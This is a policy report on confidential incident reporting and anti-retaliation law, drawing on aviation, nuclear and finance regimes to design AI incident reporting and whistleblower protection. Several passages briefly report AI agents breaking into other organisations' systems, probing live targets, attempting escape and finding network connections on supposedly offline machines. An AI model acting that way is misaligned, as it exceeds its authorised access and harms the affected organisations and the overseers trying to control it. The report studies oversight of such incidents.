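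Florida's Supreme Court went further in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017), holding that the federal Act did not override patients' right under the state constitution to see records of adverse medical incidents. But a federal appeals court read the privilege more broadly in *In re BayCare Medical Group* (2024). It held that documents prepared for a Patient Safety Organization can stay privileged even if the hospital also uses them for other purposes.

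A nurse filling in an incident form may not know whether a patient's lawyer will read it, and so may write less. AI legislation could easily create the same problem. If a developer must report an incident to the state and also wants to share a frank analysis with other developers, its lawyers will ask whether the duty to report makes the analysis available to plaintiffs. Legislators could avoid much of this confusion by requiring a short factual report, which courts could obtain in the ordinary way, and protecting a separate analysis of the causes from disclosure in court.

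### How companies benefit

These systems protect companies as well as workers. NASA strips each report of details that could identify the airline or the pilot. Under an FAA (2023) order, people cannot obtain reports from the airlines' action programmes through public-records requests, and other agencies must agree in writing to the same limits before they can see them.

Airlines can also avoid civil penalties by reporting their own violations to the FAA. *Advisory Circular AC 00-58 Self-Disclosure* (Prentice, 1999) describes this policy, which began in 1990. Broadly, an airline must report the violation before the FAA discovers it, must have broken the rule inadvertently, and must fix the cause. The FAA still learns which airline it was, so the policy offers more protection from fines than confidentiality.

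Airlines also pool safety data through the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme, which the non-profit MITRE operates. An airline can compare its rate of a hazard with the group average, but does not see the figures for any other named airline. The FAA has agreed not to use the data for enforcement.

Pooling hides each developer's incident count only if enough developers take part. If two developers learn that they averaged ten incidents each, the one that had four can work out that the other had 16. With five developers and the same average, it would learn only that the other four had 46 between them.

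These arrangements make it less risky for an airline to admit a problem before anyone has been hurt. None of them stops passengers from suing after a crash.

### Does confidentiality hide danger?

Confidentiality that makes reporting safer for companies may also keep the public from learning which companies are dangerous. For example, a patient choosing a hospital would want to know if its surgeons operate on the wrong knee unusually often, but she won't learn this from a privileged report or a national bulletin on knee surgery.

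NASA's handling of its pilot survey shows that this worry is reasonable. When the Associated Press asked for the results, a NASA official refused, partly because releasing them could reduce public confidence in airlines and hurt the airlines' business. NASA released much of the data at the end of 2007, after an outcry in Congress. Unlike ASRS, the survey had no reporters who needed protection from punishment for their own violations, so the refusal mainly protected the industry.

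Accascina proposes keeping reports confidential and making lessons public. ASRS broadly does this through its searchable database and a monthly newsletter that anyone can read. He would allow only narrow, documented and time-limited exceptions, and would not let the company involved decide alone whether publication is safe.

Withholding the company's name works well when the hazard is common to many companies. Pilots flying after the TWA 514 crash needed to know that the approach instructions were misleading, but not which airline had nearly crashed six weeks before it. When one company is much more dangerous than the rest, however, the public needs its name, so a confidential system has to operate alongside inspections, mandatory reports and lawsuits. ASRS does not keep accidents or crimes confidential from the authorities.

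### Wei and Heim's framework

Wei and Heim compare incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, rail, healthcare and nuclear power, to see what could be used in a reporting system for AI incidents. They describe each system by seven design choices: its goal, who sends and receives reports, what kind of incident it covers, how close to harm an event must come, whether reporting is compulsory, who knows the reporter's identity, and what happens afterwards.

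A reporting system's goal largely determines the rest of its design. A system can aim to help an industry learn or to hold someone accountable, and Wei and Heim found that few systems do both, because the two goals require opposite designs. The FAA addressed this by keeping enforcement and having NASA run the reporting system meant for learning. Wei and Heim suggest that AI may similarly need several systems, each with one goal.

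They also recommend collecting reports from many kinds of people. The FAA has at least eight voluntary programmes for different aviation workers, and the International Atomic Energy Agency runs separate systems for power plants, research reactors and fuel facilities. In one emergency-room study, staff identified most of the new incidents, but patients and their families found some that staff had not reported. This supports giving AI developers' employees, outside evaluators and businesses that use the models separate reporting channels.

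### The SAFE proposal

An AI version of ASRS is now under discussion. On 27 July 2026, about two dozen technology companies and other organisations formed the Open Secure AI Alliance, days after OpenAI disclosed its models' part in the Hugging Face breach. A week later the alliance proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).

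Members would have to report when an AI system enters another organisation's systems without permission, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it is unauthorised. They would also report certain near misses. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would notify victims as soon as possible, send SAFE a confidential report within four business days, publish a preliminary factual account within 30 days "when appropriate", and describe their repairs within 90 days. They would also have to preserve prompts, records of the agent's actions and the permissions it held.

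The Linux Foundation's official announcement, *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), names ASRS as a model and promises learning instead of blame, but SAFE differs from ASRS in important ways.

| | ASRS | SAFE draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Mostly individuals | Mostly organisations |
| Who receives reports | NASA, a public body outside the industry | An exchange that the industry would set up, with governments as observers |
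| Events | Near misses and hazards; accidents go to investigators | Near misses and actual breaches |
| Reporter's identity | Confidential, then deleted | Confidential, with de-identification as a principle |
| Relief from penalties | Yes, for inadvertent violations | None |

The announcement says that no single vendor or part of the industry should control SAFE's findings, and it proposes independent governance. That could make SAFE a fairly neutral recipient of reports, but a company would still be reporting its failures to a body in which its competitors and customers take part. Accascina notes that there is no public institution comparable to NASA.

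TinyFish (2026), a software company's commentary on the draft, finds that the draft includes the principle of de-identification but no working procedure for it. Removing a company's name from SAFE's findings would also achieve little if the company had already published an account of the same incident under the 30-day rule.

SAFE does not offer immunity. Under the draft, as quoted by TinyFish, "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", and TinyFish points out that a plaintiff's lawyer could demand the evidence members preserve for SAFE. Nvidia's Julien Soriano told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. But the companies most likely to object may not have been involved, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not joined by early August. In September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still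 listed SAFE as a request for comments.

Even an exact copy of ASRS would not have given OpenAI immunity for the Hugging Face breach, because ASRS excludes accidents and an agent that breaks into another company has already caused harm. An agent that tries to escape and fails is closer to the near misses that ASRS covers. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs expects such near misses to be the most valuable reports, because companies otherwise never publish them (quoted in Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*).

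Immunity may also give an AI company less reason to report than it gives a pilot. In a comment under Accascina's article, Justin Philip Flores points out that air traffic controllers can see a plane in the wrong place whether or not the pilot reports it. A waiver therefore gives the pilot a good reason to report, but much less reason to a developer that has the only logs and expects nobody to find out.

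GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses, requiring independent investigations of the serious ones, and piloting safe harbours to encourage candour. It notes that Californian officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body whose members include the largest developers, argues that voluntary channels suit near misses better and that broad mandates could discourage companies from sharing early warnings.

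The forum's members have an interest in avoiding mandates, but penalties can indeed discourage companies from looking for problems. European aviation rules offer a reasonable compromise. They require reports of listed serious near misses, allow voluntary reports of everything else, and protect people who make either kind.

### Can a handful of companies be anonymous?

ASRS can keep an airline pilot anonymous because there are many thousands of them. An AI company would be harder to conceal, since only a few train the most advanced models and people in the field follow them closely. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had attacked real targets because a configuration error had left their evaluations connected to the internet. If a bulletin had described this incident without naming Anthropic, engineers at other laboratories would have had only a few companies to consider,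 and they would probably have learned through gossip which one it was within days.

SAFE's broad membership would help a little to hide who filed a report. Many organisations run agents built on other companies' models, so a report that an agent misused a stored password could have come from any of a hundred members, but only a few could have reported a problem with a model still in training. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* lists SpaceXAI and Thinking Machines Lab among the partners, but the absence of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google makes that second group even smaller.

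The recipient could publish less. For example, it could wait until three companies had reported the same kind of failure and then describe only what the cases had in common. It might report that agents found unused network connections on machines that staff believed were offline, and that the remedy was to test the connection from inside the machine. Most engineers could act on that without knowing the model, date or company.

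But waiting is dangerous, because a warning can come too late. The pilots of TWA 514 died six weeks after a near miss that could have warned them, and a quarterly bulletin might not have reached them in time. An organization that receives AI incident reports could send every developer a short warning within days and hold back the fuller account. Rivals might still guess the source, but the public and the press would have fewer details to identify it from.

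De-identification protects an employee in a small team even less, because her managers would recognise their own incident in any warning. The test engineer would also need her employer to agree in advance not to punish her, as the railroads do.

Companies may need anonymity less than this suggests, at least for incidents that will come out anyway. OpenAI has begun publishing incidents under its own name. *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company disclosed six more in September 2026. But a company that chooses which incidents to publish can leave out the most embarrassing ones. De-identification would be most useful for near misses that left no trace outside the company, because no victim could recognise the story and outsiders would not otherwise hear it.

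## Court and agency records under anti-retaliation laws

Confidential reporting protects a worker only while her employer doesn't know who reported, or has promised not to punish anyone. If the employer finds out and dismisses her, she needs an anti-retaliation law. The US Congress has passed these laws industry by industry, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department, enforces 25 of them. Court and agency records under these laws give some idea of how well similar laws might protect people who report AI incidents.

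### How a claim works

Imagine that the test engineer works at a nuclear power plant. She tells her manager that somebody has disconnected a safety alarm, and a month later the company dismisses her. Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act protects nuclear workers who raise safety concerns. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American reactors, lists what she would have to show in its *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report*:

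- she made a protected disclosure;
- her employer took an adverse action against her, such as dismissal;
- the people responsible for that action knew about her disclosure;
- the disclosure was at least part of their reason.

An employer's knowledge of who made a report is hardest to prove when the report was anonymous. If a manager correctly guesses who wrote it and says nothing, the worker has to prove that the manager guessed.

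The last item on the list is the contributing-factor test. The engineer has to show only that her report probably played some part in her dismissal, not that it was the main reason. A dismissal soon after the report, or a sudden change in her performance reviews, can help show this. The employer must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway. This standard is higher than "more likely than not", and courts often explain it as "highly probable".

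Suppose the plant was also cutting jobs, and a judge thinks there is a 60% chance that the engineer would have lost hers even if she had kept quiet. She would lose if the law required her to prove that she would otherwise have kept her job, but she would win under the contributing-factor test, because a 60% chance does not meet the clear-and-convincing standard.

The worker starts by complaining to OSHA. The law firm Conn Maciel Carey describes what happens next in *Proposed Changes to DOL's Administration of Whistleblower Protections*. Investigators check that the complaint meets the law's basic requirements, ask the employer for its side, let the worker reply, interview witnesses and read documents. OSHA sometimes tries mediation. Under the aviation, nuclear and finance laws, either side can then ask a Labor Department judge to hear the case afresh, and can appeal the judge's decision to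 a review board and then to a federal appeals court. Some laws let the worker move the case to an ordinary federal court if the Department takes too long.

| Law | Subject of the report | Time to complain | Can the worker move the case to a federal trial court? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupational Safety and Health Act, section 11(c) | Workplace safety | 30 days | No, only the Labor Department can sue |
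| AIR21 | Aviation safety | 90 days | No |
| Energy Reorganization Act, section 211 | Nuclear safety | 180 days | Yes, after a year without a final decision |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Fraud at public companies | 180 days | Yes, after 180 days without a final decision |

The time to complain generally runs from the day the employer tells the worker of its decision, even if she learns the reason later. Section 11(c)'s thirty days is very short for someone who has just lost her job and must find a lawyer. The section is also harder to use because it lacks the contributing-factor test, so the worker must show that she would not have been punished if she had not made the report.

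A worker who wins can get her job back, lost pay with interest, compensation for other losses and her legal costs. AIR21 and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act also let the Department order her reinstatement while the employer appeals.

### Murray v. UBS

Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for the bank UBS, and had to certify that it reflected his own views. According to Global Relay's *Murray v UBS*, he said he had come under pressure to change his research. He told his manager, and UBS dismissed him in 2012, saying it was cutting jobs. Murray complained to the Labor Department under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at companies such as Enron. The Department did not reach a final decision within 180 days, so he sued.

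The judge told the jury that Murray's report counted as a contributing factor if it "tended to affect in any way" the decision to fire him, according to Employment Law Worldview's *U.S. Supreme Court Holds SOX Whistleblowers Not Required to Show Retaliatory Intent*. The jury found for Murray and decided that UBS had not proved it would have fired him anyway. Miller Nash's *We Can't Have No Retaliation* reports an award of $653,300 in back pay and $250,000 for non-economic harm, plus about $1.77 million in legal fees and costs. The fees and costs were almost twice the damages, which suggests that such a case would be hard to bring without a lawyer willing to wait for payment.

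In 2022 a federal appeals court threw out the verdict because the jury had not considered whether UBS acted with "retaliatory intent". The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in February 2024, holding that a whistleblower must prove that the report was a contributing factor but need not prove retaliatory intent (SCOTUSblog, *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC*). The Court found no intent requirement in the statute and could not reconcile one with how the law divides the burden of proof (Sherry, 2024, *SOX whistleblowers need not prove retaliatory intent*).

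The employer usually has the evidence about why it dismissed someone, so the law requires it to prove that it had a sufficient independent reason. If workers first had to prove hostility, many would lose before the employer had to prove anything. An employer can also punish a report without hostility. For example, the AI engineer's manager might like her but move her to a dull job because her report has made the team tense. If the Sarbanes-Oxley test applied to her report, she could win without proving that he meant to hurt her.

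Lawyers disagree about how much the decision changed. Holland & Knight's *No Retaliatory Intent Required?* (2024) tells employers that there is "nothing new", because the Act still prohibits intentional discrimination and the Court only ruled out the need to prove animus. Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Reverses Second Circuit in Favor of Whistleblower Plaintiff* (2024) agrees that intent in this weaker sense remains part of the claim, but predicts that the ruling will matter beyond Sarbanes-Oxley, since about a dozen other federal whistleblower laws use the same standard. Several other appeals courts had already rejected the requirement, so the ruling mattered most in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, where the Second Circuit's decision had applied. NT Lakis' *Supreme Court Rules SOX Does Not Require Whistleblower to Show Retaliatory Intent* points out that employers everywhere can still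 win by proving that they would have acted the same way without the whistleblowing.

The Supreme Court sent the case back, and in February 2025 the appeals court threw out the verdict again and ordered a new trial, 13 years after Murray's dismissal. This time it objected to the words "tended to", which could have let the jury find for Murray even if his report had not affected the decision to dismiss him.

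### How complaints end

OSHA received 14,125 retaliation complaints in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. It docketed 3,352 for investigation and completed 3,245 investigations. Many of the other complaints were outside its authority, and OSHA has since changed its online form to direct people with such complaints to the right agency.

In fiscal 2023, according to an earlier set of OSHA statistics, investigators upheld 23 of 3,649 complaints (0.6%). Another 868 (24%) ended in a settlement, OSHA dismissed 2,154 (59%), workers withdrew 562 (15%), and 42 moved to court. OSHA handles relatively few aviation, nuclear or finance complaints in any year, so the table gives totals for 2018 to 2023.

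| Law | Outcomes | Upheld | Settled | Dismissed | Withdrawn | Moved to court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 11(c), workplace safety | 12,957 | 0.8% | 27% | 54% | 19% | 0% |
| AIR21, aviation | 484 | 2.7% | 17% | 68% | 12% | 0% |
| Section 211, nuclear | 159 | 1.3% | 27% | 57% | 11% | 4% |
| Sarbanes-Oxley, finance | 803 | 1.1% | 19% | 58% | 10% | 11% |
| All laws that OSHA enforces | 19,003 | 1.1% | 24% | 57% | 16% | 2% |

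OSHA upheld only two nuclear complaints in six years. These figures are weak evidence of how many workers suffered retaliation, because different situations can produce the same result. Suppose 25 of every 100 complaints are justified. Employers settle 24 of them, OSHA upholds the other, and the other 75 workers lose because their claims are weak. The law would be working perfectly. Suppose instead 60 are justified, but 35 of those workers lose or give up because they can't prove what happened. Employers would still settle 24 complaints and OSHA would still uphold one.

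Each explanation has some support. Settlements are more than 20 times as common as upheld complaints, and an employer with a poor case has good reason to settle before an investigator finds against it. OSHA counts settlements as positive outcomes for the worker, but its statistics don't give the amounts, so some employers may have paid a little to end weak claims and others may have paid a lot to keep strong ones quiet.

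Some strong cases also leave OSHA before it decides them. Eleven percent of the Sarbanes-Oxley complaints moved to court, as Murray's did. If he had won his final trial, OSHA's table would still have listed his complaint as moved to court, not upheld. The table also leaves out workers who lost at OSHA and later won before a Labor Department judge.

More surprisingly, workers with the contributing-factor test did not do clearly better than those without it. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, which uses the test, 21% of complaints were upheld or settled, compared with 27% under section 11(c), which does not. The test may still help workers, since a dispute over a bank's research is probably harder to investigate than a complaint about a missing guard rail. But a legislature that copies the test into an AI law shouldn't expect many findings for workers unless somebody can investigate their claims properly.

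OSHA's whistleblower program had 145 staff in 2023 and 114 in 2025, when it completed about 28 investigations per staff member. The average open investigation was 151 days old, down from 187 a year earlier. A full investigation usually takes longer than that, because open cases are only partway through. If cases arrived steadily and all took equally long, an average age of 151 days would mean each took about ten months.

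OSHA warns that a large backlog could deter workers from reporting hazards. Its budget request for fiscal 2027 proposed keeping only section 11(c), which accounts for about 70% of complaints, and moving the other 24 laws to a new Office of Civil Rights in the Labor Department. That might speed up workplace safety cases. Any benefit to people with nuclear, aviation or finance complaints would depend on how quickly the new office could learn those industries. Conn Maciel Carey notes that the Department had not explained how the change would work.

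### Aviation and the case against Boeing

Aviation's confidential reporting system does not protect pilots or mechanics from retaliation by their employers, so in 2000 Congress passed AIR21, an anti-retaliation law covering airlines and their contractors. In December 2020, after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, Congress explicitly extended the law to aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers.

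Complaints did not obviously rise after the extension. OSHA docketed 67 AIR21 complaints in fiscal 2020 and 57, 61 and 64 in the next three years. The pandemic may have hidden an increase by shrinking the industry, and some manufacturing workers had already used the older version of the law.

John Barnett, a former quality manager at Boeing's factory in South Carolina, was one of them. He complained in January 2017 that Boeing had retaliated against him for raising safety and quality problems, which Boeing denied. OSHA dismissed his complaint, and he asked for a hearing before a Labor Department judge. He died in March 2024, more than seven years after filing the complaint, while he was still giving evidence ahead of the hearing. Boeing settled a wrongful-death lawsuit by his family in 2025. The settlement doesn't establish whether Boeing retaliated, and the long wait would have been a heavy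 burden on him even if he had eventually won.

### What is hard to put right

A worker with a mortgage to pay may accept a small settlement now instead of waiting five years for an even chance of a large award. Much of the AI engineer's loss would be in shares. A court would have to decide whether to value them on the day the company dismissed her, the day they would have vested, or the day of judgment, and at a fast-growing company these values could differ by millions of dollars. An order to rehire her may not help much either if she would return to the same manager.

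An employer can nearly always give another reason for dismissing a whistleblower. AI companies have an especially convenient one, because an engineer who wants to prove that an agent escaped will probably copy confidential logs, and the company can say it dismissed her for that. Under the contributing-factor test, it would have to prove that it would have dismissed anyone who copied such files. Records of how it treated other employees who did so would be good evidence, but a small company may never have had another case.

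Informal exclusion is even harder to prove. Even if the engineer found out that a manager had quietly warned another company about her, she would still have to show that her report was part of the reason. In 2024, only 41% of the discrimination concerns that reactor workers brought to the NRC met the four requirements for a case. The NRC checks those requirements against the worker's own account, before investigating whether it is true.

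### Secret tips and large awards in finance

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, tries to make reporting worthwhile even for people whose careers suffer for it. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires the SEC to protect the identity of people who send it tips, with some exceptions for legal proceedings. Anyone with a lawyer can stay anonymous until the SEC is ready to pay an award. Companies may not use contracts to stop people from contacting the SEC.

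If a tip leads to sanctions of more than $1 million, the SEC pays the source between 10% and 30% of the money it collects. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), it awarded more than $60 million to 48 people that year. The previous year it awarded over $255 million to 47 people, according to the law firm Phillips & Cohen in *SEC Office of the Whistleblower Awards Over $60 Million to Whistleblowers*. About $98 million of that went to two people who shared one award, so a few cases can change the total greatly.

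The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, but two people sent around 12,000 of them. Dividing $60 million in awards among the other 15,000 gives an average of $4,000 per tip. This is only a rough guide, since the awards were mostly for tips from earlier years and a well-informed insider has a much better chance than the average tipster. But for the AI engineer with $2 million to lose, the expected award would have to be far above average to make up for even a small risk of dismissal.

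The rules are also meant to influence when and how people report. In fiscal 2025 the SEC reduced eight awards because the person had waited unreasonably long to report, and four because the person had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it. People don't have to tell their company first, but doing so can increase the award. An AI programme with similar rules would give an engineer a reason to report an escape promptly, and could still pay her something if she had helped to cause it.

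However, if the company pays no sanction, there is no money to share. One source in fiscal 2025 saved SEC staff a lot of time but received no payment because the SEC had not collected any money. Most AI near misses would have the same problem, as they may not break any law. The maximum penalty for one violation of California's SB 53 is $1 million, which would not exceed the SEC's threshold. To reward people who report near misses, a legislature would have to pay for useful information whether or not a regulator later fined anyone.

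Dodd-Frank also bans retaliation and provides for double back pay. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that this ban protects only people who have reported to the SEC. Someone who told only her manager must rely on Sarbanes-Oxley. A worker who follows the usual advice to raise a problem internally first can therefore have weaker protection than one who goes straight to the regulator.

### Watts Bar

While the Labor Department can compensate a nuclear worker under section 211, the NRC can penalise the company that retaliated against her. The NRC can also act without proof of retaliation. It calls a workplace "chilled" when a chilling effect has spread to several people or a whole group. If it finds a chilled workplace that needs correcting, it typically sends the company a public letter asking for a plan to fix the problem.

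One such letter went to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a utility owned by the US government. In 2009, TVA had accepted an NRC order after investigators concluded that another of its plants, Browns Ferry, had demoted a mechanic for raising a safety concern. The TVA Office of the Inspector General's *Request for Final Action* (2017), which includes a review by the consultants NTD, lists the warnings that followed. A 2013 survey put TVA's Watts Bar plant in Tennessee in the bottom tenth of the industry for workers' willingness to raise concerns, and its scores had fallen since 2009. TVA drew up an improvement plan, but it didn't work.

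In late 2015 the NRC began to look into the department that ran the Watts Bar reactor, using inspections, interviews and allegations from staff. On 23 March 2016 it sent TVA a letter, *Chilled Work Environment for Raising and Addressing Safety Concerns* (2016). The NRC had found no serious safety violations, but it concluded that operators did not feel free to raise safety concerns because they feared retaliation, and that people outside the control room had unduly influenced those inside it. It gave TVA 30 days to send a plan, asked for an assessment by people independent of the department, and told TVA to inform the workforce about the letter promptly.

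TVA replied within the deadline. Electricity Forum's *TVA will outline changes made to limit chilling environment* reports that a TVA executive acknowledged that, while TVA was preparing to start a second reactor, some workers may have felt intimidated or thought that production mattered more than safety. TVA listed 51 corrective actions, but in its analysis it called the problem a "degraded work environment" and blamed much of it on poor communication.

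NTD, which had reviewed more than 400 interviews, thought this missed the main cause. It found that managers had harassed and intimidated staff, that workers did not trust them, and that several of the plant's leaders still denied there was a problem. It predicted that the 51 actions would not have a lasting effect. TVA objected that NTD's information was out of date and questioned its methods. But TVA generally agreed with the recommendations and accepted that management had created the chilled environment.

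The improvement was slow. In September 2016 NRC inspectors found that conditions had improved in the operations department but saw weaknesses in others. Workers and others filed 34 allegations about Watts Bar with the NRC that year, the most for any American plant. Sixteen came in the last four months, after TVA had made many of its changes. In March 2017 the NRC reported that TVA had not carried out parts of the 2009 order and had given the NRC inaccurate information about this.

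The 2009 order required TVA to check dismissals and other punishments for signs of retaliation. TVA did not do this properly at Watts Bar between November 2014 and August 2016, according to an NRC press release (2017). TVA and the NRC went to mediation, and in July 2017 TVA accepted a second order that required executive reviews of personnel decisions, more training and independent audits at all three of its nuclear plants. The NRC agreed not to impose a fine.

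The NRC later tried to fine TVA over its treatment of two former employees elsewhere in the company who had raised concerns about a chilled work environment. In August 2020 it proposed a penalty of $606,942 and barred an executive from nuclear work for five years. TVA told Utility Dive that it had investigated the same events and reached a different conclusion. According to *Nuclear Employer Alert*, a bulletin for employers, one disputed point was a TVA report that accused one of the workers of being "disrespectful" to a director. The report's examples included her complaints about a chilled environment and about reprisals by that director.

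In February 2021 NRC staff withdrew their findings of deliberate misconduct on three of the four violations. That November an NRC licensing board ruled for TVA on three of the violations and part of the fourth. Five days later the staff dropped the whole case, including the fine, as the NRC's *Rescission of Escalated Enforcement Action and Order Imposing Civil Monetary Penalty* (2021) records. The NRC had taken only a few months to decide that the operators at Watts Bar were afraid, but it could not sustain these two retaliation findings, even though it is a specialist regulator with its own investigators.

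By 2025 the NRC was receiving only three allegations a year from people who worked at Watts Bar, down from 34 in 2016, though it may have counted them differently in the two years. The drop is consistent with workers regaining trust in their managers, and so having less need to go to the regulator, but also with workers giving up on the regulator.

### Asking the whole workforce

NRC inspectors routinely interview workers at every plant, so the agency doesn't have to rely on the number of allegations to tell these explanations apart. In 2024 they interviewed workers at St. Lucie, a Florida plant where allegations from people on site had risen from four to 20 in a year. Six of the concerns were about discrimination. The NRC closed all six without substantiating any, and a third of the workers involved decided not to pursue theirs.

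NRC inspectors interviewed about 75 people in the operations department. They found that senior managers' behaviour had created a chilled environment, and that most operators would not use their chain of command to raise nuclear safety concerns. If the NRC had looked only at individual claims, it might have concluded that nothing was wrong. On a return visit the following March, inspectors found no new problems.

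The findings depended heavily on who was interviewed. Another team had spoken to 12 people from four other departments at St. Lucie, and they said they felt free to raise concerns. An AI regulator could similarly miss a problem in the team that tests a developer's unreleased models if it interviewed only sales staff and product designers.

Interviewing everyone in a department also makes it harder to punish the people who spoke, because the employer can't tell from the visit whether a particular worker complained, especially if inspectors come regularly. In their model of intimidation, Chassang and Padró i Miquel similarly recommend that the authority sometimes intervene without a report. The interviews can also reveal fear among workers who have never complained and have no adverse action to challenge in court.

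This would be harder at an AI company, where one person in a team of twelve is much easier to identify than one of 75 operators. The NRC leaves most of its smaller licensees out of its published allegation statistics because an employer with few workers could more easily identify the source. An AI regulator might have to combine interviews from several teams or companies before publishing its findings, and tell each company only enough to fix its own problem.

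It would also need some power over companies that don't want to change. TVA needs NRC licences to run its reactors, and even so the 2009 order did not prevent the problems at Watts Bar. A letter to an AI developer that needs no licence would work only if the developer feared embarrassment, or if its customers or investors cared about the answer.

Reviewing punishments before they take effect may be the easiest part to copy. A panel outside an engineer's chain of command could stop a retaliatory dismissal before she lost her job and her shares or needed to sue. But if the panel reviewed only the dismissals of people who had reported something, it would need a list of their names, and managers would learn who was on it. Reviewing every dismissal in the teams that test and monitor models would be safer, and would mean perhaps one or two cases a year in a team of twelve.

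## Cases of people who raised concerns about AI, 2020 to 2026

There are no complaint statistics for AI like those that OSHA and the NRC publish. The evidence comes from a small number of disputes, most of which became public because one side talked to the press. Each side has reasons to leave things out. The worker may want her job back or a settlement, and the company may have to protect other employees' privacy as well as its own reputation.

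The press tends to call everyone in these disputes a whistleblower, although their concerns were quite different. A few people reported a specific incident or hazard, such as a tool that made wrong predictions. Many more warned generally that AI is becoming dangerous, or objected to a product or policy. An investigator could check the log of the test engineer who found an agent online, but when someone thinks her company is moving too fast, her employer can disagree in good faith.

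### Timnit Gebru at Google

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's AI ethics team. In 2020 she and several colleagues wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, including the energy they use and the biases they learn. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google staff from it. She set conditions for doing so and said she would agree on a date to leave if Google refused them. In December the company told her it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her.

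Google said the paper Timnit Gebru had co-written ignored too much relevant research. It also objected to an email in which she had criticised its diversity efforts to colleagues. Nobody has established how much the paper, the email or her conditions for staying each contributed to Google's decision to end her employment. She was defending research about a whole class of systems and had not reported an incident.

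Two months later Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, and said she had moved confidential files out of the company. She had reportedly been searching her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. OpenAI later gave similar reasons for dismissing several employees, saying they had mishandled information.

### OpenAI in 2024

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in the spring of 2024. He had worked on its superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI #8* that the detailed account of why he was dismissed is his own. Aschenbrenner says he wrote a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to keep foreign spies from stealing its models, and that he received a formal warning after sharing it with board members.

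OpenAI later dismissed him for leaking. He says the "leak" was a safety planning document that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment, after removing anything sensitive. He also says OpenAI told him the memo was why it was firing him instead of warning him again. OpenAI denied that the concerns he took to the board led to his dismissal.

If his account is right, the memo was a contributing factor even if he also broke a rule about documents. No court has examined either account. His memo was about spies, so even proven retaliation would be weak evidence of how OpenAI treats someone who reports a misbehaving model.

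Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, resigned the same spring. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he stood to lose nearly $2 million in vested equity unless he signed a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. He refused, and OpenAI backed down after journalists wrote about the agreements.

His stake was about as large as the test engineer's in the earlier example, but he had good reason to expect to lose all of it, while she faced a 20% chance of losing hers. At least one person at an AI company was therefore willing to risk almost $2 million to stay free to speak. It is harder to know how many others signed, because former employees who take the money and keep quiet don't come to public attention.

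This dispute is clearer than the others because OpenAI had put the condition in writing. Readers don't have to infer a manager's motives to see that Kokotajlo would have been penalized for speaking.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" and that whistleblower laws mostly cover illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. They asked companies to stop using such agreements to prevent criticism about risk and to set up an anonymous way to reach boards, regulators and outside experts. They also asked companies to promise not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed.

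Six of the letter's 13 signatories signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Their anonymity is probably the episode's best evidence of fear, since the letter contained no accusations of specific failures. OpenAI replied that it welcomed debate and already had an anonymous hotline.

The letter was a general warning and a set of demands. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* raises the lack of detail as an objection in its title. But the signatories complained that their agreements stopped them from being specific, so the lack of detail could mean either that they had nothing specific to report or that they had something and could not safely say it.

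Platformer also describes a quieter way for a company to deal with critics. Executives lose enthusiasm for a safety or ethics team and cut its funding. After some members speak out, the company dissolves the team and announces that its work is now everyone's responsibility. A worker on the team loses her role without being dismissed. She would find it very hard to prove retaliation, because companies often reorganise teams for ordinary reasons.

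Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, resigned in May 2024. According to thezvi's summary in *OpenAI*, Leike said when he resigned that the company had become increasingly hostile to safety work and had deprived the team of resources. He was criticising the company's priorities, and a company can set its priorities badly without retaliating against anyone.

### An objection to a product

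According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to the launch of an "adult mode" for ChatGPT and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to the issues she had raised, and that she had discriminated against a male employee because of his sex. She denies this.

Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger whistleblower law, present the case as part of a pattern. They acknowledge that almost no one can prove the firing was retaliation. The main public evidence that it was is the timing, which is weak evidence when someone's job is to raise objections. If an executive raises a concern every month, any dismissal will come within a month of one.

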